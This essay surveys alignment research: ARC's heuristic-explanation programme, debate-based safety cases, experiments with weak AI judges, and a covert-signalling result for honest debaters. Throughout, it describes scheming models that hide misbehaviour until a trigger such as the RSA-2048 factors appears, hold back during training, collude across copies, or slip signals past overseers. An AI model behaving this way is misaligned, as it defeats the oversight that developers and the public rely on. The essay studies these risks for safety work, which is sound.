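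ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. This failed because V needed no advice and could just run the circuit on a few random inputs. With the present property, a circuit may have exceptions that testing would never find, since for n = 100 only about one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the relevant inputs to a random circuit is an exception. Developers would have the same problem testing a model that misbehaves only in very rare circumstances.

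V is less strict than a proof checker. A circuit for n = 10 that leaves its first ten bits alone and scrambles the other twenty has roughly a 37% chance of having property P, so V has to accept this structure as a possible reason, even though most such circuits lack the property. If ARC had written 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a statement about short proofs that most complexity theorists, including ARC's researchers, think is false.

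If the conjecture is true, every circuit with this very surprising property has a feature that short advice can identify. ARC would then have more reason to expect the same of trained networks, whose low error rates are also surprising. But the advice might take too long to find, and it might not resemble an explanation. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it might stop believing that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. Trained networks might still have explanations, since training may never produce the circuits that lack them.

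Nobody appears to have settled the conjecture. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an outside summary of the programme, lists a follow-up by John Dunbar on wide neural networks. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

Refuting the conjecture would be difficult too, because a critic would have to show that every possible V fails somewhere. Presenting a family of circuits with a proof that they all have property P would not be enough, since V could accept that proof as advice. So although the conjecture is exact, it does badly on Naor's test of falsifiability.

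Opinion outside ARC is divided, and one of its researchers reported that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Matolcsi mentions the Hadamard conjecture as a difficulty for the broader principle. This conjecture states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but the team could not find a simple reason why it should be true. ARC is therefore more or less committed to saying either that the Hadamard conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the reason.

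### Estimating rare failures

Suppose developers can test a model 10,000 times. A model that causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 runs has a 90% chance of causing none in testing, and one that does so once in a trillion runs will almost certainly cause none. Over a billion uses, the first model would cause about 10,000 catastrophes and the second probably none.

ARC hopes to tell such models apart by looking for an explanation of how a catastrophe could happen, without needing an input that causes one. For example, a model might misbehave only when a cryptographic hash of its input equals a particular value. Nobody could find that input, but an estimator could treat the hash as random, as cryptographers do with a random oracle, and calculate a small probability of misbehavior. Developers could then train the model to lower that probability.

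*Low Probability Estimation*, also by Matolcsi, gives an example in which this goes wrong. A model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once, and each of these extremes appears in one prompt in 5,000. If the three are independent, they coincide about once in 125 billion prompts, but if they always occur together, they coincide once in 5,000. The correct figure depends on the people who write the prompts, so the network's weights may not contain it. ARC's answer is that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model has learned about such patterns. Matolcsi found this reasonable, but after more than a year at ARC he still could not explain what the phrase "what the model knows" was supposed to mean.

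A scheming model could also wait for a signal that is hard to include in any estimate. In an old example of Christiano's, the model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody can yet factor. Any distribution of inputs that developers can write down today gives the right factors an astronomically small probability, so training against the estimate would barely affect this behavior. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that this problem needs a more sophisticated method, which it does not have.

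A model that is waiting for a signal may have its own estimate of how likely the signal is. Extracting that estimate would help, but Matolcsi notes that doing so is the ELK problem again, so "we just got back to where we started".

The experimental evidence is modest. ARC reports that a method inspired by heuristic explanations beat plain sampling on small language models but did not beat a search for inputs that trigger the rare behaviour.

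### Detecting an unusual cause

For anomaly detection, developers would first collect many cases in which nobody tampered with the cameras, and explain why the cameras showed the diamond. If the model later produced the same picture for another reason, the detector would raise an alarm.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi asks what counts as a different reason. He imagines a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in training, and an honest AI guard that shoots them down with nanobots of its own. The diamond is safe, but because the cause is new, the detector may raise a false alarm. A broader definition of the usual reason could make the detector miss a theft. A scheming model that has always done whatever would gain it power behaves well in training and later steals the diamond for the same reason.

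ARC's proposed remedy is to detect tampering when it is only half finished. If an honest guard carries out only half of its plan, the thief may get the diamond, but all the cameras will show the same thing. If a dishonest guard tampers with only half of the cameras, they will show different things. Matolcsi calls this a clever idea but doubts that it has much to do with heuristic explanations. The remedy also fails when the thief tampers with the cameras, because an honest guard that does half its work will protect only half of them. ARC accepts this objection and has no answer yet.

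*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes tests of a wide range of simpler detectors on models built to behave oddly in some settings. The detectors discriminated well on some tasks, but none worked in every case.

### Matching sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete aim, which Neyman (2025) describes in *Competing with sampling* as outperforming random sampling at understanding what networks do. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview of the programme from one ARC researcher's perspective, treats this aim as central.

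Sampling means running a network on random inputs and averaging the results. The matching sampling principle holds that, for any architecture and any degree of precision, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances of that architecture. ARC has not fully defined "mechanistic", but its rule of thumb is that such an estimator never relies on unexamined behaviour resembling examined behaviour.

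The overview illustrates this with a problem about whole numbers. Each number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 otherwise. For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so its value is −1. The problem is to estimate the average value of all the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. If 60 of 100 sampled numbers have the value +1 and 40 have −1, sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. A mechanistic estimator starts from the heuristic assumption that the two values are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. Under that assumption, the sample provides no information about the other numbers, so the estimator adds the sample's total of 20 to zero for the rest and divides by about a billion, which gives about 0.00000002. Mathematicians have proved that the true average is close to zero for large ranges.

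An estimator can do very badly if the assumptions behind it are wrong. ARC claims that there is always a further argument that would correct the estimator if given to it as advice, which is the no-coincidence principle again.

ARC's best result so far is an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons (simple layered networks) with random weights. The algorithm estimates a network's average output from its weights by carrying a statistical summary of the inputs forward through each layer, and it reaches a chosen precision with less computation than sampling. ARC has run a public contest to improve it. The result supports the principle for particular kinds of random network but does not prove it in general, and training makes networks very unlike random ones.

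For a trained network, ARC would watch the training, record each new structure as it appears, and pass it to the estimator as advice. If program obfuscation is possible, as most cryptographers believe, a network's finished weights could hide everything except its inputs and outputs, so the plan now assumes access to the whole training run. Matolcsi had already pointed out that a company might keep adapting an old base model, in which case ARC might have to ask the company to train a new one.

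The programme has changed in other ways since 2024:

| Earlier aim | Aim in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A formal language for heuristic arguments throughout mathematics | Estimators that beat sampling on particular architectures |
| Explain the behaviours that matter most, within a limited budget | Explain all the structure that a network has learned |
| Accept some facts about a computation without explanation, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns | Accept only facts about data from the outside world |
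| Detect behaviour with an unusual cause | An optional extra, "mostly on the back burner" |

The researcher who wrote the overview also says that, as far as he can tell, nobody at ARC can explain how anomaly detection would work. So the last step of the early plan, on which ARC had expected quick progress, is now the least developed.

### Shifting the difficulty to earlier steps

The critics worried mainly about brute facts. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because it learned the pattern from its training text, and there is no deeper reason inside the network. ARC has to accept some facts like this without explaining them. But if it accepted "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" as a brute fact, the explanation would be worthless. Matolcsi could not see how ARC would decide which facts to accept. He gives the ambitious plan roughly no chance of success, while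 his former colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20%.

In 2026, a researcher who had recently returned to ARC replied to him that ARC no longer needs a line because it looks for the simplest facts about the data that imply the network's performance. The fact about "Obama" takes up a tiny part of a network, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts would not choose it. This is a good answer in principle, though ARC has not tried it on a real model.

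The new answer also means that ARC has to explain every computation a network performs. The researcher conceded that the changes "shift the difficulty to the earlier steps of the agenda", but denied that this was a shell game. If ARC fails to explain a network that plays chess, whose rules are known, it can no longer blame brute facts. The researcher, who defends the programme, thus agrees with the relocation objection but argues that the move is worthwhile because failure would now be visible.

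A reader of the 2024 overview raised a different objection, that heuristic explanations were useful but only loose associations justified basing everything else on them. The reader compared this to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to base all of physics on cellular automata (simple grid programs). An ARC researcher called it probably the best critique they had received, admitted that ARC had focused too narrowly on one form of explanation, and did not claim to have fully rebutted it. He defended a mathematical approach partly because interpretability research, which studies the insides of networks, had rarely beaten simpler methods at practical tasks. The reader answered that by this standard Darwin would have earned no credit until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops.

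### Which links have support

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explains why he came back to run ARC and names two bets. He thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding an explanation for what a network does is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. ARC cannot yet fully explain even the tiny networks in its AlgZoo collection, which are trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list.

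| Link | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Surprising behaviour always has an explanation | Long experience in mathematics and physics, and an unsettled conjecture about circuits |
| Finding it costs little more than training | An analogy with the history of mathematics |
| Explanations beat sampling on random networks | Working algorithms for some kinds of network |
| They also do so on trained networks | No non-trivial case that ARC fully understands |
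| They work with data from the real world | Calculations for very simple cases |
| A low estimate means that the model is safe | Needs a formal definition of harm, which ARC has hardly worked on |
| They can tell a real diamond from a faked picture | No exact statement of the claim |

Only the third link has results that an outsider can check, and the links closest to the original question have the least support. This is partly deliberate. ARC's researchers say the later problems will be easier to state once they have working explanations. That is sensible, but they made a similar promise about anomaly detection years ago.

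What counts as harm may be the hardest question to formalise. A reader of Christiano's post objected that alignment is a relation between a model, what people meant and the situation they were in, so it cannot be recovered by studying the network alone. The reader argued that researchers doing formal work move this problem into an abstraction, such as a "catastrophe detector", and then proceed rigorously. The 2026 overview partly concedes the point by calling the choice of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the programme.

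In replies to readers, Christiano says developers would ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated, and the estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over. He does not expect an explanation to report the attempt itself. If a takeover were so thorough that an investigation would find nothing, he would ask what investigators would find if they first shut down all the AI systems, though he admits that this is far from bulletproof. This is the same problem as ELK's example of the diamond and the tampered cameras. If ARC's present work succeeds, it would deal with rare failures that people can recognise, but would leave the problem of failures they cannot recognise largely unsolved, as it was in ELK.

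The greater precision still helps. Christiano thinks that if the present bet fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, whereas no experiment could have shown that the original diamond problem was unsolvable. He estimates that the next few years of work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, which he considers a good result for a small organisation. However, a developer writing a safety case today could not use the chain, because nobody has stated its final claim precisely enough to assign it a probability.

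## Whether alignment assumptions can be tested, and what the lists leave out

Anyone with a computer can attempt a factoring challenge without permission, and anyone can check the answer. A success is evidence against the security of every scheme that relies on numbers of that size being hard to factor. None of the premises behind debate or ARC's programme has all of these properties, though some come closer than others.

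The check is the hardest part to reproduce. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) define an AI system's security as cryptographers would, with a game that an attacker wins by making the system misbehave. Scoring the game requires deciding which outputs count as misbehaviour, but they conclude that for complex, general-purpose systems "neither correctness nor usefulness can be algorithmically defined". In their example, an assistant asked about the next meeting answers that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. They therefore assume a rule that decides whether each output is helpful and harmless, and build the game on it. A factoring challenge needs only a multiplication to check an answer, whereas the rule for an AI system has to settle most of what people disagree about.

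### Five premises compared with factoring

| Premise | What would refute it | Who could run the test | Would the result hold for the next model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges are right on most questions | A trial in which they often err on questions with known answers | Any research group, but only where the answers are known | Partly, because a stronger model may raise harder questions and argue more persuasively |
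| The model explored fully in training | A strategy within its reach that earns clearly more reward | The developer, or outsiders with access to the model and its training | No, each training run needs new evidence |
| Arguments are stable | Many useful arguments that a few wrong sub-claims would overturn | Anyone with a sample of real debates | Yes for the same argument, but a new model will write different ones |
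| The setting tolerates some errors | A short series of bad actions that does serious harm | The developer, or outsiders with access to the setting | No, a more capable system may need fewer actions |
| The no-coincidence conjecture | A proof that no algorithm of the required kind exists | Any mathematician | Yes, but it concerns circuits, and trained networks need a further argument |

The conjecture is exact but hard to refute. The other assumptions would be easier to refute in a particular case, but people would first have to agree on what "most" or "serious" means. Buhl and colleagues raise this problem in their safety case. They suggest comparing human judgement with the truth in fields such as mathematics, but point out that good results there might not extend to questions nobody can check. Judges might also share unknown biases, and it is unclear what error rate would be low enough.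 Such a trial could therefore show that the premise is false, but could not establish it for the questions that matter most.

Assumptions about exploration are hard to test for a different reason. A model that held back in training might also hold back when tested for it, whereas a number is equally hard to factor whether or not anyone is studying it. If testers find no better strategy, that is good evidence only if their search did not depend on the model's cooperation. Researchers can also compare the model with other models or look for signs of holding back inside the network, but so far none of these methods gives a guarantee.

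The premise that the setting is low-stakes can be partly checked with arithmetic. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if the most damage one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If a decision can cost at most £1,000 and the system makes 500 of them between retrainings, then at most £500,000 is at risk. The developer knows the number of decisions, but the most damage one decision can do depends on the cleverest available misuse of it, which the developer knows only as well as its testers can imagine it. The system may also become more capable while it works, because the safety case relies on continued training.

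Stability comes closest to a good cryptographic assumption, but a general claim about it takes a lot of work to confirm. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, at most one question in 25,600 could have an unstable argument. To be 95% confident of that by sampling, researchers would have to examine about 77,000 questions without finding an exception. The newer protocol avoids this work because its critic measures the stability of each argument as it arises.

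The premises also differ in who has a reason to attack them. Breaking a famous cryptographic assumption earns a researcher recognition and requires no one's consent. Refuting the claims about exploration or the setting requires access that the developer controls, and the developer would usually prefer that the claims hold up. The most damaging error found so far in the theory of debate was in a published theorem, which outsiders could check using only the paper. Years without a refutation would therefore be much weaker evidence for a premise about a company's private system than they are for the hardness of factoring.

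### Experiments with weak judges

The premise about judges has the most experimental evidence, much of it from AI judges. Results from AI judges are relevant because Buhl and colleagues would use a model to simulate human judges during training. They need people to judge well and the model to judge as those people would. Their main worry about the model is that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system it is training.

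Most of the earlier positive results came from experiments in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, so some of the benefit may have come from the debaters telling the judge what it said.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge the whole problem. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed, and the judge, a weaker model, decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, so the researchers could check every verdict against tests or a known solution.

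A judge that approves every answer would look good on plain accuracy, scoring 70% if 70% of the answers are right. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising right answers and another for recognising wrong ones. The judge would score only 41% on macro-F1 in that case.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 when a critic joins | Correct verdicts for which the judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
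|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

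The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two changes are not. Where the critic helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. This matters for training because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for it.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the answer alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the other two. In the gpt-oss pairing, for example, the judge mostly stopped working through the problem once a critic had given its opinion, and summarised that opinion as if it were testimony. The gap between the models' problem-solving abilities did not predict the result. The Gemini judge could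 solve only one puzzle in eight and still benefited.

In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. The strong models were right 76% to 91% of the time when they checked answers, so a judge that relies on the critic will still make many mistakes. The experiment moved much of the burden from the judge to the critic. This is a gain when the critic is better than the judge, but a safety case would then need a premise about how reliable the critic is. Developers can test that premise on code, where they know the answers, but not on the research questions they want to use debate for.

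The experiment also gives little reason to expect that a result for one model will hold for another. Five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and the successful pairings were also the most capable. The results also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions, with a simpler prompt cutting the first gain in the table from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers check, for the tasks they care about, whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge verifies its claims. They measured the quality of verdicts but did not train any model on them, so the study doesn't show whether the gains would last if a model were learning to exploit the judge.

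They also found that the critic's first message accounted for almost the whole gain and that further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. They tested a second proposer arguing independently on programming problems, and it did not help as much as a critic. In theory, debate helps mainly by following a dispute down to a small point, but these debates had only two rounds of speeches and did not break the question into smaller ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about the deeper protocols that the theorems cover.

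Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and three co-authors of how oversight changes with the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. It used four games: a debate, the party game Mafia, a game about backdoors in code and a war game. The researchers measured the difference in Elo, the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. They studied nested oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. At the same Elo gap, oversight succeeded more often in debate than in the other three games. It succeeded less often in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

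Nesting does not remove this problem, because smaller steps are safer but there are more of them. Suppose overseeing a much stronger system succeeds 50% of the time in one step, while each of two half-sized steps succeeds 75% of the time. Both steps then succeed about 56% of the time. With four smaller steps that each succeed 88% of the time, all four succeed about 60% of the time. A developer who relies on the premise about judges therefore has to state how large a capability gap it covers, and a success rate measured on today's models is likely to be too high for the next ones.

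### An attack that the proofs did not cover

Even a list of premises that passes every test may omit one. A recent example comes from cryptographic systems that prove a computer ran a program correctly. In the basic version, the prover commits to a claim, and the checker then sends it random questions, called challenges. The Fiat–Shamir method removes this exchange by having the prover calculate the challenges itself, as hashes of what it has already sent. The security proofs assume that the hash function behaves like a random oracle, so that the prover cannot arrange a convenient challenge.

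A simplified example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a prover claims that a program's two outputs, a and b, are both zero. The checker picks a random number r below 101 and tests whether

(1 − r)a + rb = 0 (modulo 101).

If a is really 5 and b is really 7, the false claim passes only when r = 48, so the checker would accept it about once in a hundred attempts. Practical systems use far larger numbers, which makes this chance negligible.

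Under Fiat–Shamir, r is a hash of the program's text and the claimed outputs. A dishonest prover can write a program that calculates this hash and then outputs a = r and b = r − 1. If r is 30, the outputs are 30 and 29, and the test gives (−29 × 30) + (30 × 29) = 0. The test gives 0 for every other r too, so the checker accepts the false claim that both outputs are zero.

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov published an attack in 2025 that exploits this kind of self-reference. According to *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026), the attack breaks a class of natural protocols that people already use, whichever hash function they choose.

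The failed premise was that a real hash function can stand in for a random oracle. Cryptographers had stated it openly, and Goldreich and his critics had disagreed about whether the known counterexamples, which were artificial, mattered.

The attack also needed the program to be able to compute the hash used to check it, a condition that was not apparent from the stated premise. Proofs in the random-oracle model don't need to exclude this, because a random oracle is an endless table of random numbers, which no program can contain. A real hash function is a short program that fits easily inside another one, so the condition became important only when engineers replaced the random oracle with a real hash function.

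Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, was less alarmed about the practical danger. He described the newly vulnerable situations as only slightly less weird than earlier ones and "still highly contrived", but he thought the result made general proofs of security for Fiat–Shamir impossible. How contrived they are depends on who writes the program. Fenzi points out that many modern systems prove statements about programs that an attacker may have supplied, and such an attacker has exactly the control the attack needs.

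Fenzi extends the attack to systems that first run a program to generate the equations they will prove, including variants of two known designs, Spartan and Aurora. The attack works whenever a dishonest prover can prepare a convincing proof before the statement is fixed. His remedy is to calculate the first challenge from the generated equations instead of from the program. He proves that this makes the system as sound as the underlying protocol is for equations not generated by a program. The overlooked condition became a design rule within about a year.

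The theory of debate makes a similar idealisation by treating human judgement as a black box that gives correct verdicts. Real judges make mistakes, and a system trained on large amounts of human writing may learn to predict those mistakes. It could then choose arguments that lead to the questions people get wrong. This cannot happen in the theoretical model, so a theorem may leave it out. Buhl and colleagues do consider this possibility, imagining a system that misbehaves only where human judgement fails to catch it.

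### What honest debaters can disclose

A theorem about correct verdicts also doesn't cover what else a debate conveys. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO, gives a mathematical example. A debater that has to show a bridge is unsafe can do so truthfully and still choose and slant its evidence so that readers also come to suspect neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

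The paper uses a version of the 2023 doubly-efficient debate protocol for questions with uncertain answers. At each step the prover reports the probability of the next result, and the cross-examiner can stop the debate and challenge a report it considers wrong. Both sides work from samples, so the rules have to allow small errors. The prover can use this tolerance to signal whether a hidden fact is true, by making every report slightly too high if it is and slightly too low if it isn't.

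Signals of this kind add up. Suppose somebody signals yes by biasing a coin to land heads 51% of the time, and no by biasing it to land heads 49% of the time. An observer learns almost nothing from one toss. After 10,000 tosses, the expected number of heads is 5,100 for yes and 4,900 for no, with a typical variation of about 50, so an observer who guesses yes when most tosses land heads and no when most land tails will be right about 98% of the time.

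In the paper's protocol, a prover can bias each report by up to 1/(16d) and still win almost exactly as often as an honest one. Since d is at least 150 and grows with the computation's sensitivity to errors, this bias is at most 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. The paper proves that the information disclosed grows at least in proportion to the square of the bias times the number of steps, until there is nothing left to disclose. At a bias of 1/2,400, the guaranteed disclosure reaches its maximum after several million steps.

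These figures come from a proof of concept. With the same constants, settling a single challenge could take some 20 million human verdicts, so nobody will run this protocol with real judges. The result shows that an unintended channel can exist even when a theorem about honest verdicts is true, but it does not measure how much a practical debate would leak.

The proposed mitigation lets the cross-examiner also object when the reports have drifted in one direction over a window of recent steps. With a window of 100 steps, the cross-examiner can detect a bias about a tenth as large as it could without the mitigation. In the corresponding theorem, a prover with a true claim and no bias wins at least 60% of the time, and one with a detectable steady bias wins at most one time in 150. A longer window requires more work from the checker. The guarantee covers only the strategy studied in the paper,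 and a prover could probably evade the test by alternating high and low reports in a pattern that its intended reader knew.

Buhl and colleagues saw part of this problem. They define honesty as giving correct answers, and they warn that debate might miss a research paper whose claims are true but subtly misleading. They also note that true sub-claims can support a false conclusion if a word changes meaning between them. Suppose one sub-claim is that staff reviewed every critical file, where "critical" means a file that handles passwords, and another is that only critical files can do damage, where the word also covers files that delete data. Both are true, but they do not imply that staff reviewed every dangerous file. A judge who sees only one of them will not notice the change in meaning. Cross-examination can catch the inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate cannot, and Buhl and colleagues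 hope that somebody will combine the two.

### Failures with a common cause

The inequality for combined assumptions holds even when assumptions fail together, so joint failures don't undermine a plain list. They are a danger for arguments that use one safeguard as a backup for another. In the debate safety case, for example, developers hold several debates about a finished research paper and use the paper only if every debate comes out in its favour.

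The debates may all miss a flaw for the same reason, such as a blind spot in the simulated judge, just as the ten papers all shared one theory. A developer who multiplies together each debate's chance of missing the flaw assumes the misses are independent, whether or not the list includes that assumption.

Researchers could test to some extent whether debates fail independently by planting flaws in papers and counting how many get past every debate. If each of five debates missed 10% of the flaws and the failures were independent, only one flaw in 100,000 would get past all five. If 4% did, the failures would have a common cause. The test would cover only the flaws that researchers think to plant.

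A system that was secretly pursuing another goal could undermine several parts of the safety case at once. It might hold back in training, misreport, as the simulated judge, what people would say, and time its errors to do the most harm. Buhl and colleagues consider whether the copy that advises staff could cooperate with the copy in the datacentre, and note that the system might interfere with the resets that separate its sessions. Copies might also arrive at the same plan without communicating, because they would reason alike. The sketch lists these possibilities as objections that a finished case would have to answer. Until then, they are a reason to distrust any calculation that multiplies small probabilities, because the failures may not be independent.

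### Whether a tidy argument misleads

Some critics think a well-organised safety case makes people less careful. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that have become bureaucratic exercises that confirm a decision already made. They think AI safety cases could end up this way because they concentrate on the moment of release. Engineers argue that an aircraft is safe by pointing to decisions made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, and test flights without a crash are only part of that evidence. Feakins and colleagues want developers to keep a similar record for AI, from the choice of training data to the system's retirement.

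Feakins and colleagues also found a weakness in some of the published sketches. One sketch cited evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but did not explain why that evidence was enough. They object to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. This criticism also applies to the plan of giving separate premises to separate research groups. They report a harsher view from alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

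The best-known example of paper safety is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for some thirty years, and had treated the work as paperwork. It also concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Critics can therefore cite the inquiry as evidence that a safety case may reassure people falsely, and defenders as evidence that a careful one saves lives.

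Defenders of stated premises can also reply that people would have missed an unstated premise even without a list. Leaving out the random-oracle assumption would not have helped any cryptographer notice the danger of self-referring programs sooner. Because the assumption was written down, researchers knew what the attack had refuted, and Fenzi could prove which change repairs it. In the bridge example, researchers could likewise identify the gap by comparing a precise guarantee of correctness with everything else that a transcript reveals.

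This reply is convincing about finding mistakes, but the objection is also about how people behave once they have a list. A manager who would have asked for more tests may not ask when every box in a diagram is full. There appears to be no controlled comparison of how carefully people examine a system with and without a safety case, so both sides have little more than examples to support their views of that effect.

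One partial remedy is to make completeness itself a premise, as Buhl and colleagues do twice in their sketch. The first claim is that the truth-finding process that debate imitates has no further problems, and they suggest supporting it with evidence that enough people have looked for some. The second is that they have identified all the relevant ways the system could do harm, which they would support by consulting experts. No test can confirm either claim, but one good counterexample would refute it, and anyone who has read the sketch can look for one.

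A reader can then assign a probability to the list being complete, as with any other premise. If four premises are each 95% likely and nothing is missing, the claim is at least 80% likely. A 20% chance that something important is missing lowers that minimum to 60%. The disclosure result appeared sixteen months after the sketch and exposed a gap in the sketch's definition of honesty. Nobody has shown that this gap would lead to serious harm, but it suggests that a doubt of only a few per cent about completeness would have been too small.
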